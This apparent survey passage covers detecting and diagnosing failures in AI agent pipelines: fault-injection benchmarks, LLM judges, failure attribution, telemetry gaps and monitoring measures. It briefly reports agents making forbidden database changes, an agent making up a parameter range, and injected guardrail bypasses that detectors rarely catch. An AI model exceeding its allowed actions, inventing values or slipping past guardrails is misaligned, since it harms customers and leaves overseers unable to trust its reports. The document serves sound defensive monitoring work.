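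The chosen fault rates also affect comparisons between policies. Gupta's main fault setting made 15 to 20 per cent of tool calls fail, a much higher rate than most payment services normally have. In Babu and Agrawal's benchmark, self-healing beat retrying by only 1.2 percentage points at fault rates up to 30 per cent, and most of its overall lead came from the two highest rates. A shop with a reliable payment service might gain very little from self-healing on visible errors.

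The second factor can also vary. Every task in Li's main experiment ended by asking that each action happen exactly once. Removing that request raised the duplicate rate from 12 to 22 per cent on faults that a quick lookup could have resolved. The tasks' simplicity may also matter. Tao and Yin's main tables have at most 12 rows, and a wrong total is probably harder to spot in a table with thousands.

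Testers can inject only the faults they think of. A standard list of timeouts, missing tools and wrong values would not have included Claude Code's idle-session bug.

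## How well automated methods find the failing step in a trace

A trace of the double refund could contain everything needed to explain it: two spans for the payment request, the timeout between them, and a single confirmation. But a busy shop's agent produces far more traces than its staff can read. A person or program reading them must notice that a run went wrong, name the kind of fault, and locate the step or component where it arose. Most published tests cover only the last task. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that one of the largest tests starts from runs already known to have failed, but the shop does not know that its customer received 60 dollars.

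### Noticing that a run went wrong

Developers increasingly use a second language model as a judge of what an agent did. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six such judges on agents that work with electronic health records. The test started from 193 correct runs and 416 altered copies, each with one clinical error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. A judge that flags everything would catch every error, so Ghafouri measured the difference between two rates:

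Δ = P(judge flags the faulty run) − P(judge flags the correct original)

The table gives the results for errors that leave the agent's final answer unchanged, with judges instructed to check each step.

| What the judge receives | Δ | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 7% |
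| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

The result in the first row was nearly inevitable. A judge can't react to an error that doesn't appear in the material it is given, just as an agent can't react to a fault that doesn't appear in its context, so the expected value of Δ is zero.

Adding the agent's reasoning to the material a method examines lowered the detection of misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning can repeat the wrong value.

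Ghafouri also combined the judges with a program that applies fixed rules, for instance that a required laboratory check must come before an order. Together they caught 97 per cent of the injected errors. A run counted as correct only if it passed rule-based checks of this kind, so this figure can't show how often the rules would raise a false alarm.

### Ten faults in five applications

AgentChaosBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), tests all three tasks on faults in the software around the model. Its five applications write database queries, books, social-media posts and web pages, and evaluate job candidates. Each has three to five cooperating agents. The researchers chose five inputs per application and ran each input once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults, producing 275 traces. They removed every marker of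 the injection and checked each faulty trace for the intended signal.

Five language models read the traces, without examples or special training, and ranked the eleven possible answers. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8 per cent of the 250 faulty traces, compared with 9 per cent for random guessing. In the traces where the fault had a location, it named the right component 31 per cent of the time and got both the fault and the component right 22 per cent of the time.

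The next table shows how often the right fault was among a detector's first three answers. Each row covers 25 traces.

| Injected fault | Evidence in the trace | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | Error status | 24 | 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 23 | 20 |
| A tool is slow | About 15 extra seconds | 11 | 9 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 | 3 |
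| Another agent is slow to reply | Extra delay, often hard to separate from normal work | 7 | 13 |
| A tool's output is corrupted | Changed content | 4 | 5 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | Unexpected tool | 3 | 5 |
| The same call repeats | Three or more identical calls | 2 | 6 |
| A guardrail is bypassed | A recorded "pass" | 1 | 1 |
| An oversized response fills the context | Unusually long output | 0 | 1 |
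| No fault | Nothing unusual | 22 | 24 |

DeepSeek gave 85 correct answers on traces with a fault, 47 of them for the two faults that raise an explicit error. For the other eight faults, it was right in 38 of 200 traces (19 per cent), less often than three random guesses among eleven options would have been. It was right on 22 of 25 fault-free runs, but a detector that always answered "no fault" would have been right on all 25. The detectors usually answered "no fault" when a guardrail had been bypassed.

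These figures probably understate what a team could achieve. The repeated call is the clearest example. All 25 of those traces contain at least three calls with the same tool name and input, and the summary given to the detectors included a count of repeats. A one-line rule would have found them all, but the best of the five models found 12. The rule might need exceptions, since one trace contained 1,591 identical status checks by the agent framework itself. A duration threshold would also catch many of the slow tools. Zhang, Li and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work, and they didn't test trained detectors or the strongest models now available.

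Giving the detector more text did not help. The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens and reached 638,000, so most of the models could read only a compact version with one line per span. DeepSeek could read both. With the full traces, it ranked the right fault first in 21.6 per cent of cases, slightly less often than with the compact version, at 8.6 times the cost. When the researchers ran it again, 48 per cent of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy stayed within a percentage point. A single diagnosis from such a detector is therefore a weak reason to change the software.

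### What a reference run adds

Several of these faults are visible only by comparison, because an output of 50,000 characters may be normal for one task and far too long for another. The researchers gave three of the Qwen models a reference run on the same input alongside the faulty trace. This raised Qwen3-14B's recall (the share of cases with the right fault among its first three answers) by 55 percentage points on oversized responses and 35 points on slow tools. Averaged over all faults, the gain was 10.7 points for this model and 4 to 5 points for the two smaller ones.

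The reference run didn't help detect bypassed guardrails, where recall stayed the same or fell by up to 5 points. The two records look alike because the guardrail approves the request in the reference run and the injected fault forges an approval in the faulty run. The benchmark's description is slightly puzzling because it defines the fault as letting through a request that the guardrail should block, but attributes this result to the input being harmless. If the inputs were harmless, the traces may not have contained the evidence a detector needed, so the near-zero scores could be due as much to the test as to the detectors.

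A detector can judge a guardrail's approval only against something outside both the trace and the reference run, such as the policy the guardrail should have enforced. Detecting corrupted output also requires outside information, such as the true value from the original database. Recall on corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points when the detector had the reference run, because a plausible wrong value doesn't look corrupted even next to a different one.

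The double refund falls between these cases. A reference run can reveal the second payment request, but two requests may be correct if the customer returned two items. To tell whether the second request is an error, the shop needs a list of the returned items and the rule that it refunds each one once.

A real shop would also have more trouble getting a good reference run. In AgentChaosBench, every agent used the same local model with random variation in its output switched off, so the fault caused most of the differences between paired traces. With agents as variable as those in Kraishan's experiment, a comparison will show many differences unrelated to the fault.

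### The search for the decisive step

Most research on automated diagnosis looks for mistakes by agents, a task known as failure attribution. It took shape in 2025 with Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The aim is to find the decisive error, which they define by an imagined correction. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the action at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would rescue the run:

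*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The best method with GPT-4o for finding the agent at fault was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best method for finding the failing step was right in 14.2 per cent. On the shorter runs, a model that read the whole log at once found the failing step less often than random guessing would.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) had experts mark every error in 148 traces, and they found 841. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18 per cent in identifying the kind and location of errors in research tasks, and 5 per cent in coding tasks. Nearly all the models scored zero at recognising failures to retain context or instructions, the category closest to Claude Code's idle-session bug. *AgenTracer* (2025) produced labels automatically by replaying runs with corrections and by injecting faults. A small model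 trained on those labels beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18 per cent.

General models have improved much since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted newer models with Who&When transcripts. The table compares these models' best results with the best from 2025, and adds two results for RecordRoute, a trained program described below.

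| Failures | Method | Exact step found | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-4o, 2025 | 20% | 19% |
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra, 2026 | 52% | 19% |
| Who&When, long runs | GPT-4o, 2025 | 8% | 4% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 39% | 4% |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | RecordRoute, 2026 | 27% | 9% |
| Who&When Pro, injected errors | RecordRoute, 2026 | 89% | 31% |

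The 39 per cent is 11 of 28 runs, so the true rate could be from about 24 to 58 per cent, but the improvement over 2025 is still too large to be chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't close the gap. Their own figures give some reason for optimism, since on the short runs the five commercial models found 43 to 52 per cent of the steps, while the seven small open models found 8 to 22 per cent.

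The main experiment suggests that small models' internal activations contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, to pick out the failing step. With Qwen 7B, the probe found 48 per cent of the failing steps in short runs, compared with 14 per cent for the best prompt. But the probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model didn't, so part of the difference may come from patterns specific to this dataset.

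More elaborate ways of using a model have brought moderate gains. *BLADE* (2026) found the failing step 57.6 per cent of the time, averaged over five sets of failures, compared with 52.0 per cent for a single prompt containing the whole transcript.

### Word statistics against language models

A very simple program can appear to perform well when it is trained on labelled examples. RecordRoute (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts words and short strings of characters in each step, and learns from past failures to rank the faulty step above the others in the same run. It needs no language model and takes about 9 milliseconds per trace on an ordinary processor.

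RecordRoute found 89 per cent of the failing steps in Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 failures are synthetic. According to *ReCast* (2026), each was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and the result was kept only if the run then failed. This identifies the failing step much more reliably than a person reading a log. But RecordRoute found only 27 per cent of the failing steps in the 218 natural failures in TraceElephant, and 37 per cent in 126 natural failures from Who&When.

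Differences in trace length and training data explain some of this drop. Traces average about six steps in Who&When Pro and 27 in TraceElephant. RecordRoute had thousands of injected failures to learn from but only one or two hundred natural ones. Length can't explain the whole drop, though, because the 126 runs from Who&When average only nine steps.

Injected errors probably also leave recognisable traces in the wording or format of a step. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words and withheld the task, accuracy on the injected errors fell by only four points, so the program can't have relied much on what the steps were about. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found 49.0 per cent of the failing steps overall, slightly fewer than the 49.4 per cent that always choosing the last step would have found.

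The researchers ran three language models on the same failures without any additional training. The best of them on TraceElephant, Qwen2.5-14B, found 52 of the 218 failing steps and RecordRoute found 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen2.5-14B is also an old, small model. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52 per cent on short Who&When runs, which appear to be among the 126 on which RecordRoute scored 37 per cent. A current frontier model is probably better at finding the failing step in natural failures, though word statistics are cheaper to use.

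Other statistical detectors have also had limited success. *StepFinder* (2026), a small trained model, beat earlier methods based on language models on Who&When with much less compute. In Duan and colleagues' test on TraceElephant, however, it found only 11 per cent of the failing steps, less than half as many as Qwen2.5-14B. *TripletAD* (2026) treats the failing step as an anomaly and located it in 68.8 per cent of 363 test traces from Who&When Pro. Most of those traces have only two or three steps, and choosing a step at random would have been right about 36 per cent of the time. Language-model judges have located the failing step in up to 73.9 per cent of text traces from the same benchmark, but they were tested on a different selection of traces.

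### Labels that blame the wrong part

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and the labels for natural failures are uncertain. The three experts who annotated Who&When spent 84 hours on it, were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgements, and settled the uncertain ones by discussion. The definition of a decisive error refers to a corrected run, but the experts worked from the logs and had no corrected runs to compare.

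The definition also covers only agents' actions. When the wrapper sends the second refund request, there is no agent's mistake to correct, so a method built on this definition has no right answer. The same problem affects the dataset's long runs, which are the Magentic-One failures mentioned earlier. Their labels attribute the failure to an agent even where a content filter ended the run, so a detector that correctly named the filter would be scored as wrong. Wang and colleagues re-examined these runs and also found that faults often entered before the step labeled decisive.

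*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking for this kind of error by changing the harness or the environment, rerunning the same work, and seeing whether the failure persists. It also recommends that a named person make any attribution with serious consequences, such as a change to a reported result.

Another simplification makes the published scores higher than a team should expect in production. AgentChaosBench and Who&When Pro put one known fault in each faulty trace, and a detector only has to find that one. The traces in TRAIL contain 5.7 errors on average, most of them with a medium or high impact. *Aegis* (2025) comes closer to TRAIL, injecting about 2.6 errors into each of its 9,533 runs. Some failures may not be due to a single step, and *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes a dataset, MP-Bench, that accepts several plausible steps as correct. The share of faulty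 runs is also artificial. In AgentChaosBench, ten out of eleven traces contain a fault. In production, nearly all traces would be fault-free, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Simpler automatic labels require the same caution. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted results, and recorded both what the calculator returned and what the agents then used. Three common labels (whether the final answer was correct, whether the agent visibly rechecked the result, and whether the fault spread) disagreed systematically. Execution limits and model-server failures also changed what the labels measured.

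### Tools for human readers

Software can make a trace easier for a person to read, even if it can't yet be trusted to name the cause of a failure. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed DiLLS for teams of agents under one coordinator. It arranges a log in three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the individual operations. A language model writes the summaries and marks which parts succeeded or failed, but the developer decides what went wrong.

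Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed Magentic-One run with DiLLS and another with a plain chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 4.50 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. Three developers examined each case under each condition, and all three reported the same failure 58 per cent of the time with DiLLS and 20 per cent of the time with the log.

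The study had no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real or had affected the outcome. The developers may have agreed more because they were right more often, or because they followed the same hints from the same summary. In the second case, a mistake in the summary would mislead all three and leave them more confident. Sheng and colleagues reduced this risk by asking participants to cite evidence from the log, but they didn't have anyone test a diagnosis by fixing the system.

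InconLens, by Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), compares several runs of the same task. It proposes milestones, such as having found the required market data, and shows which runs reached each one. Comparing the logs line by line is of little use because two runs may use different tools in a different order. The developer can correct the milestones and then open the log at the point where the runs diverge.

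In the case study, a developer examined several runs in which Magentic-One tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished, but some got further than others. In the less successful runs, the agents kept searching the web for prices, while in the others they switched to writing a script to fetch the data. The logs showed that a website had started requiring visitors to prove they were human, and that the agents had kept trying without any explicit execution error. Comparing the runs revealed both the obstacle and a way around it, whereas a reader of only one failed run might have concluded that the agent searched badly.

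This example is persuasive, but the developer had advised on the tool's design. Five other specialists tried InconLens on the same case and rated the workload as low, between 2.2 and 2.8 on a seven-point scale. They had no other tool to compare it with, and Yan and colleagues didn't measure whether the specialists' diagnoses were correct.

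## What a pipeline-level diagnostic has to record and compute

The measures and alarms of a pipeline-level diagnostic can only use what the software records, so the specification starts with the record.

### The record

The table lists what the software would have to record to expose the kinds of failure described so far. The last column compares this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, metrics and logs. Its generative AI conventions standardize the names of fields for model calls, tool calls and agents. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists these fields, but the project now maintains them in a separate repository, where some of the gaps may already have been closed.

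| What to record | Failure it helps to expose | Field in the OpenTelemetry list |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | A silent switch to a cheaper model | Both |
| Model settings | A lower default reasoning effort | Temperature, token limit and others, but not effort |
| Versions of harness, prompt and tools; active experiments | A bug that affects only some builds | Agent version, prompt name and tool definitions, but not experiments |
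| The full context sent to the model | A missing refund policy | Yes, optional |
| What the harness removed | The idle-session bug | None |
| Every tool call, with arguments and returned value | A reading from the wrong weld | Yes, optional |
| Every attempt, with its idempotency key | The double refund | None |
| Approvals and handoffs | A check that rejects valid requests | Calls to other agents, but not approvals |
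| State before and after the run | Any wrong or repeated write | None |

The diagnostic has to record the context as it stands after the harness has finished trimming it. Public records often lack this text. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analysed 4,988 runs on SWE-bench Verified whose exports did not include the prompt for each call, so it checked the size of successive prompts instead. In 500 runs the size never fell, which suggests that the harness wasn't silently condensing the history. This check is easy to run, but it could miss most of the idle-session bug. After the first cut, Claude Code dropped one old block of reasoning per turn while new messages and tool results kept arriving, so the prompt could keep growing.

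OpenTelemetry also allows recording software to truncate the messages it saves, so if the refund policy is missing from a saved prompt, a reader can't tell whether the model received it. Saving the original length and a fingerprint of each message would let the reader determine this.

The span for a tool call should record the returned value as well as the request. Ajenifujah and colleagues could distinguish missing values from misused ones only after they added returned values to their logs. If a tool acts on whatever item is currently loaded, the span should also record that item.

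Each retry needs its own span, and the software should record what it is about to do before it sends the request. If it crashes after the payment service has acted but before it records the result, the trace will show a request without a result, so the shop will know where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this interval the commitment gap and describes an event log that leaves it visible. The generative-AI fields don't cover retries, but a team can often get the attempts from ordinary monitoring of network requests.

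The record of an approval should include the information the approver used to decide. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Without safeguards, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 11.1 per cent of the conversations. Adding automatic checks before each change didn't reduce this significantly. In the traces that Im followed up, the checks rejected valid requests because they had received a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's authentication. A log with only the verdicts would have made the checks look strict, because it wouldn't have shown that this information was missing.

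The state has to come from the authoritative store. For a refund, that is the payment service's list of payments, because the agent's reply and the shop's database may both show one refund when there were two. The program that reads the list should have its own access, since the wrapper might filter what the agent's tools return. It should also read the list again some hours later, because in Li's experiments some requests took effect up to two hours after they were sent, and a single check at the end of the run would have missed them.

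### What standard telemetry leaves out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that recording software should not save instructions, inputs or outputs by default, citing storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. Tool arguments and results are also optional, so the default record is mostly metadata such as model names, token counts and durations. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, VS Code Copilot exports full traces, Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports log events, metrics and, in beta, traces.

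*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured how much worse diagnosis gets when traces leave out the content. In its simulated workflows, an agent has to update one record, such as an order. The injected fault makes an early step choose a valid reference to a different record. Every later step works correctly, so the update succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check detects the error. Five language models read 312 traces, 216 of them with a fault, in several versions with more or less detail.

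With the full trace, the models found the faulty step in 34 to 97 per cent of cases. With only generic OpenTelemetry fields, they still recognised nearly every failure, but none found the faulty step in more than 0.5 per cent of cases. Nearly all their answers named the wrong update, where the damage became visible. Hiding only the content of the agent's decision reduced the score to zero.

The experiment is evidence against the default settings more than against the standard itself, because the generic version left out content that the conventions can include. The models also recognised the failures so easily because a final check had already reported them, and the double refund has no such check. On 218 real failures from TraceElephant, full traces led to the right step only 10 to 24 per cent of the time, and traces without content never did.

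Teams can already store the full content in this format. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes 10,056 recorded sessions, with 241,674 model calls, in which each span holds the complete input and output. Those records are enough to send the same requests to a model again, but not to check a refund, because its outcome lies outside the conversation.

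*Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) describes a similar gap for coding agents. The gateway that passes requests to the model records which model answered, but not which task the request belonged to. The agent's transcript records the session but not the routing, and neither records the final outcome. The shop could join such records by putting the same order and run numbers in all of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, also found few formats that combine tool calls, the agent's claims and changes to outside systems.

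The field names may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the separate repository had no official release by late August. A dashboard that queries an old field name may show zero instead of an error, so the shop should also record the version of the conventions.

### Nine measures

| Measure | Formula | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end state | runs with the right final state / all runs | Standard in benchmarks |
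| Coverage | required items with a valid reading / required items | Tested on manufacturing agents |
| Traceable values | answer values that match a valid tool result for the same item / answer values | Tested on a manufacturing agent |
| Duplicate writes | Σ max(0, *n*ⱼ − 1) / *J* | Tested with injected faults |
| Context retained | earlier context sent / earlier context that the harness should send | Only proposed |
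| Recovery | runs with a fault and the right final state / runs with a fault | Tested with injected faults |
| Silent failures | wrong runs with no error or alarm / wrong runs | Measured in experiments |
| Success on all *k* runs | C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks | Used in benchmarks |
| Time to detection | time of the first correct alarm − time the fault began | Tested with injected failures |

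#### End state and duplicate writes

Live customer requests have no answer key for the final state, as benchmark tasks do, but the shop can check rules that must always hold, such as paying at most one refund per returned item. In the formula for duplicate writes, *J* is the number of actions the shop intended and *n*ⱼ is the number of times action *j* took effect. With 10,000 intended refunds and 100 duplicates, the rate is 1 per cent. The program has to group payments by order and item rather than by the wording of the request, which may change between attempts.

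Many teams would ask a language model to judge the transcript instead. Im found that such a judge repeated its verdict 98.2 per cent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time. People labelled 120 conversations by hand and found 11 forbidden changes. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

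A simple rule without any model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task required a change with whether one took place. It had an advantage because it used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was required. It would also pass the double refund, because the task required a payment and one took place, so a check for refunds has to count the payments.

#### Coverage and traceable values

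Both measures depend on linking each value to the right item. In the wrong-weld run, gpt-4.1 needed readings for the first four welds but took only one, for the eighth, so its coverage was 0 out of 4. A program that counted loads would have reported 4 out of 4. Similarly, the number of the weld it named appears in the trace because the agent had loaded that weld, but the agent never took a reading for it.

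*AgentAM* (2026) tested both ideas on an agent that helps set up metal 3D printing. In 495 scored runs, every scored value matched the tool's output, and the completeness check found no required quantity missing. Matching works only for values that a tool returns. When a tool's output showed that an input had been adjusted to fit the permitted range, but didn't include the range, the agent made up a range in 16 per cent of those answers. The agent stopped doing this after the tool was changed to return the range.

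#### Context retained

Suppose a Claude Code session contains 20 blocks of reasoning when the user returns after an hour. In the intended design, the first request sends 1 of the 20 blocks, and the next request sends all 21, including the new one. With the bug, the second request sends 1 of 21, the third sends 1 of 22, and so on. The first request is the same in both cases, so the bug can be detected only from the second request onward.

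A summary complicates the measure because it replaces the old text but may keep the important information. For text that must never disappear, such as the refund policy, the shop can separately calculate the share of requests that contain it word for word.

A team can detect the idle-session bug's cache misses without access to content. The OpenTelemetry list includes the number of input tokens read from the cache, and dividing that number by the total number of input tokens gives the share that came from the cache.

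#### Recovery and silent failures

A monitor that checks only for a retry followed by a success would count the double refund as a recovery, so the formula requires the right final state. It also needs a record of every fault, including those the agent never noticed, or the rate will cover only the easy cases.

The share of failures that are silent is harder to estimate, because someone has to examine runs that look normal. Suppose 40 of 10,000 runs raise an error and 30 of these end wrongly. The shop audits 500 of the other 9,960 and finds 5 wrong. That suggests about 100 silent failures, or 77 per cent of all failures. Because the estimate rests on only 5 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 230. Comparing every refund with the payment service's list would avoid this uncertainty for duplicate refunds, but not for errors that don't show up in the list.

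#### Repeated runs and time

For a task with *n* runs and *c* successes, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) is the share of all groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs and *k* = 2, the share is 3/6, or 50 per cent. The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task will succeed on all of eight runs only 43 per cent of the time, while the figure is 90 per cent for an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The second agent would suit a shop better, provided the shop can recognise the tenth task and give it to a person.

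Time to detection is undefined for a fault that nobody finds, so an average over the known cases is too favourable. The share of known faults detected within, say, a day is a better measure, though it still leaves out the faults nobody has found. A monitor that raises alarms constantly would also score well on it. To address this, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gave eleven monitors the same false-alarm budget before comparing them on injected failures.

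### Three failures under these measures

The table applies seven of the measures to the idle-session bug, the double refund and the wrong weld. The entries follow from how each failure works, since nobody was running these measures at the time. The table omits silent failures and time to detection because they measure how well a team finds failures and do not flag individual ones.

| Measure | Idle-session bug | Double refund | Wrong weld |
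|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end state | Almost normal | Flags it, if the check counts payments | Flags it, with an answer key |
| Coverage | Normal | Normal | Flags it |
| Traceable values | Normal | Normal | Flags it, if the reading must belong to that weld |
| Duplicate writes | Normal | Flags it | Normal |
| Context retained | Flags it | Normal | Normal |
| Recovery | No error to recover from | Flags it, if recovery requires the right end state | No error to recover from |
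| Success on all *k* runs | Normal, unless the test resumes an idle session | Normal, unless the test loses a confirmation | Flags it, with an answer key |

Checking the end state can catch the last two failures, but for the weld this requires an answer key that a factory wouldn't have. Without one, the shop and the factory need different measures. The welding agent writes nothing, so checking for duplicates can't show whether its answer is right. Comparing reruns wouldn't have helped either, because gpt-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in all three attempts.

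In the idle-session case, a low score for retained context shows that the harness sent too little context. A team would still need to test the agent's answers to know whether and how much the missing reasoning harmed the work. The measure is fast, though, because it requires only two requests and no judgement about quality.

### Canary tasks, strata and staged rollouts

A canary task is an artificial task with a known answer, which a team runs regularly on its live system. It has to run on the exact public version, which Anthropic's staff often didn't use. A canary for the idle-session bug would start a task, wait more than an hour, and then send at least two more messages.

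The team should assign the canaries to experiments the same way it assigns ordinary users. Suppose an experiment hides a bug in 80 per cent of sessions. One canary then has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the bug, while 14 canaries assigned independently have a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁴) that at least one will expose it. If the team places all 14 in the version that hides the bug, none of them will expose it.

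For live traffic, the team can group runs that share a condition into strata and report each stratum separately. The shop's strata might include resumed sessions, payments that timed out, histories long enough to be trimmed, and orders with several returned items. A random sample contains too few of the rare cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which 2 per cent of items are defects, so a sample of 100 contains two. If a grader misses one, its measured detection rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

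Sampling equal numbers from each stratum solves this, but the overall rate then has to weight each stratum by its real share of sessions. If 1 per cent of ordinary sessions and 30 per cent of resumed sessions fail, and resumed sessions make up 1 per cent of the total, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30, or about 1.3 per cent. The unweighted average of the two groups would be 15.5 per cent.

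To show a real change, a new version has to differ from the old one by more than reruns of the old version differ from each other. A sound version should produce almost no duplicate refunds in any rerun, so even two or three in the new version deserve attention.

In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the new version first while the rest keep the old one. Because both versions run at the same time, a slow week at the payment service affects both. The first stage has to include enough cases to reveal the fault. If 300 refunds produce no duplicate, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 refunds with no duplicate. The stage also has to last longer than the slowest trigger takes to occur. An hour-long stage could not have exposed a bug that begins after an hour's pause. For changes that might make its models less capable,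 Anthropic has promised "soak periods", in which a change runs for a time before it reaches everyone.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 1 per cent of runs are faulty, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the sound runs. In 10,000 runs there are 100 faulty ones, of which it catches 90. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound runs. Of the 585 alarms, only 90 are real, or about 15 per cent. In general, with a share π of faulty runs, a detection rate *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

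P(fault | alarm) = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

A person who spent five minutes checking each of the 585 alarms would need about 49 hours, and most of the alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to 0.9 per cent for half of them to be real.

Published detectors are not obviously better than this example. In Ghafouri's test on health records, the judge that received the tool calls and the system's responses caught 88 per cent of the errors and flagged 7 per cent of the correct runs. If 1 per cent of real runs were faulty, only about 11 per cent of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

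Where faults are common, a much larger share of the same detector's alarms are real. If 30 per cent of resumed sessions were faulty, and the detector still caught 90 per cent of faults and flagged 5 per cent of sound runs, 89 per cent of its alarms would be real. Requiring two detectors to agree also helps. If their errors were independent, they would together catch 81 per cent of the faults and flag 0.25 per cent of the sound runs, so 77 per cent of the alarms would be real. Two language models that read the same trace probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller. A count of payments per returned item is a better first check, because its false alarms come mainly from errors in the list of returns.

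A team has to measure the false-alarm rate on runs it didn't use to build the monitor. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a coding agent wrote monitors for programs that play a video game. When the agent tested each monitor on its own recordings, typically six, none raised an alarm. On new runs of the same unchanged programs, every monitor raised an alarm at least 90 per cent of the time. Six tests would be too few even on new runs, because a team needs about 330 sound runs without an alarm to show that the rate is below 0.9 per cent. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses a suitable design for measuring this rate, with 220 runs in which 100 companies appear both with and without an error.

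A real alarm can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Zhu and Pu built pairs of traces that were identical in every visible field but had different causes, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these traces contained much other detail, two of the five models named a single cause every time, whatever the instructions. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 per cent of cases, and never when told to rule out the alternatives first. A diagnostic should therefore offer "cannot tell" as an answer, and the team should test whether its model ever gives that answer.

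### Privacy, storage and the cost of judging

The refund agent's traces contain names, addresses and complaints, so recording them in full would create a second store of sensitive data. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the span.

Much of the diagnostic doesn't need the content of messages. Detecting duplicate writes requires only an order number, an item and an amount. To check which context was retained, the software can compute a fingerprint of each message with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can identify short messages by trying out guesses. Each request is then recorded as a list of fingerprints, and comparing two lists shows which messages disappeared. Canary tasks contain no real customer data, so the shop can record them in full.

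The lists also save space. An agent sends its whole history with every request, so storing each request in full repeats the same text many times. If each of 40 turns adds 2,500 tokens, the final history has 100,000 tokens, but the 40 requests total about two million. Storing each message once and referring to it by its fingerprint cuts the volume by a factor of about 20.

For real customers, the shop could keep the full content for a short time and then delete most of it. It should keep the runs with a retry, a timeout or an alarm, and a small random sample of the others. A random 1 per cent sample of all runs would include only about one of the 100 duplicates.

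Judging a run's record can cost more than storing it. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. At the July 2026 prices that Ajenifujah and colleagues list, reading 100,000 tokens once costs 10 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 cents with Claude Opus 4.7. Reading 10,000 such records would cost 1,000 or 5,000 dollars, while the shop's 100 duplicate refunds cost it about 3,000 dollars. A refund conversation is usually much shorter, but the comparison still favours running the cheap checks on every run and using a judge only on samples and on runs that those checks flag.

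Canaries are inexpensive by comparison. In the welding study, 486 attempts by six models cost 62 dollars in total, about 13 cents each.

### When a measure becomes a target

A team rewarded for a measure can improve the number without improving the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a search tool that achieves perfect recall by returning everything. A welding agent could reach full coverage by reading every weld, even when four would do. The shop could reach a duplicate rate of zero by never retrying, but some customers would get no refund. A harness could retain its full history by never trimming it, but the history would eventually be too long for the context window.

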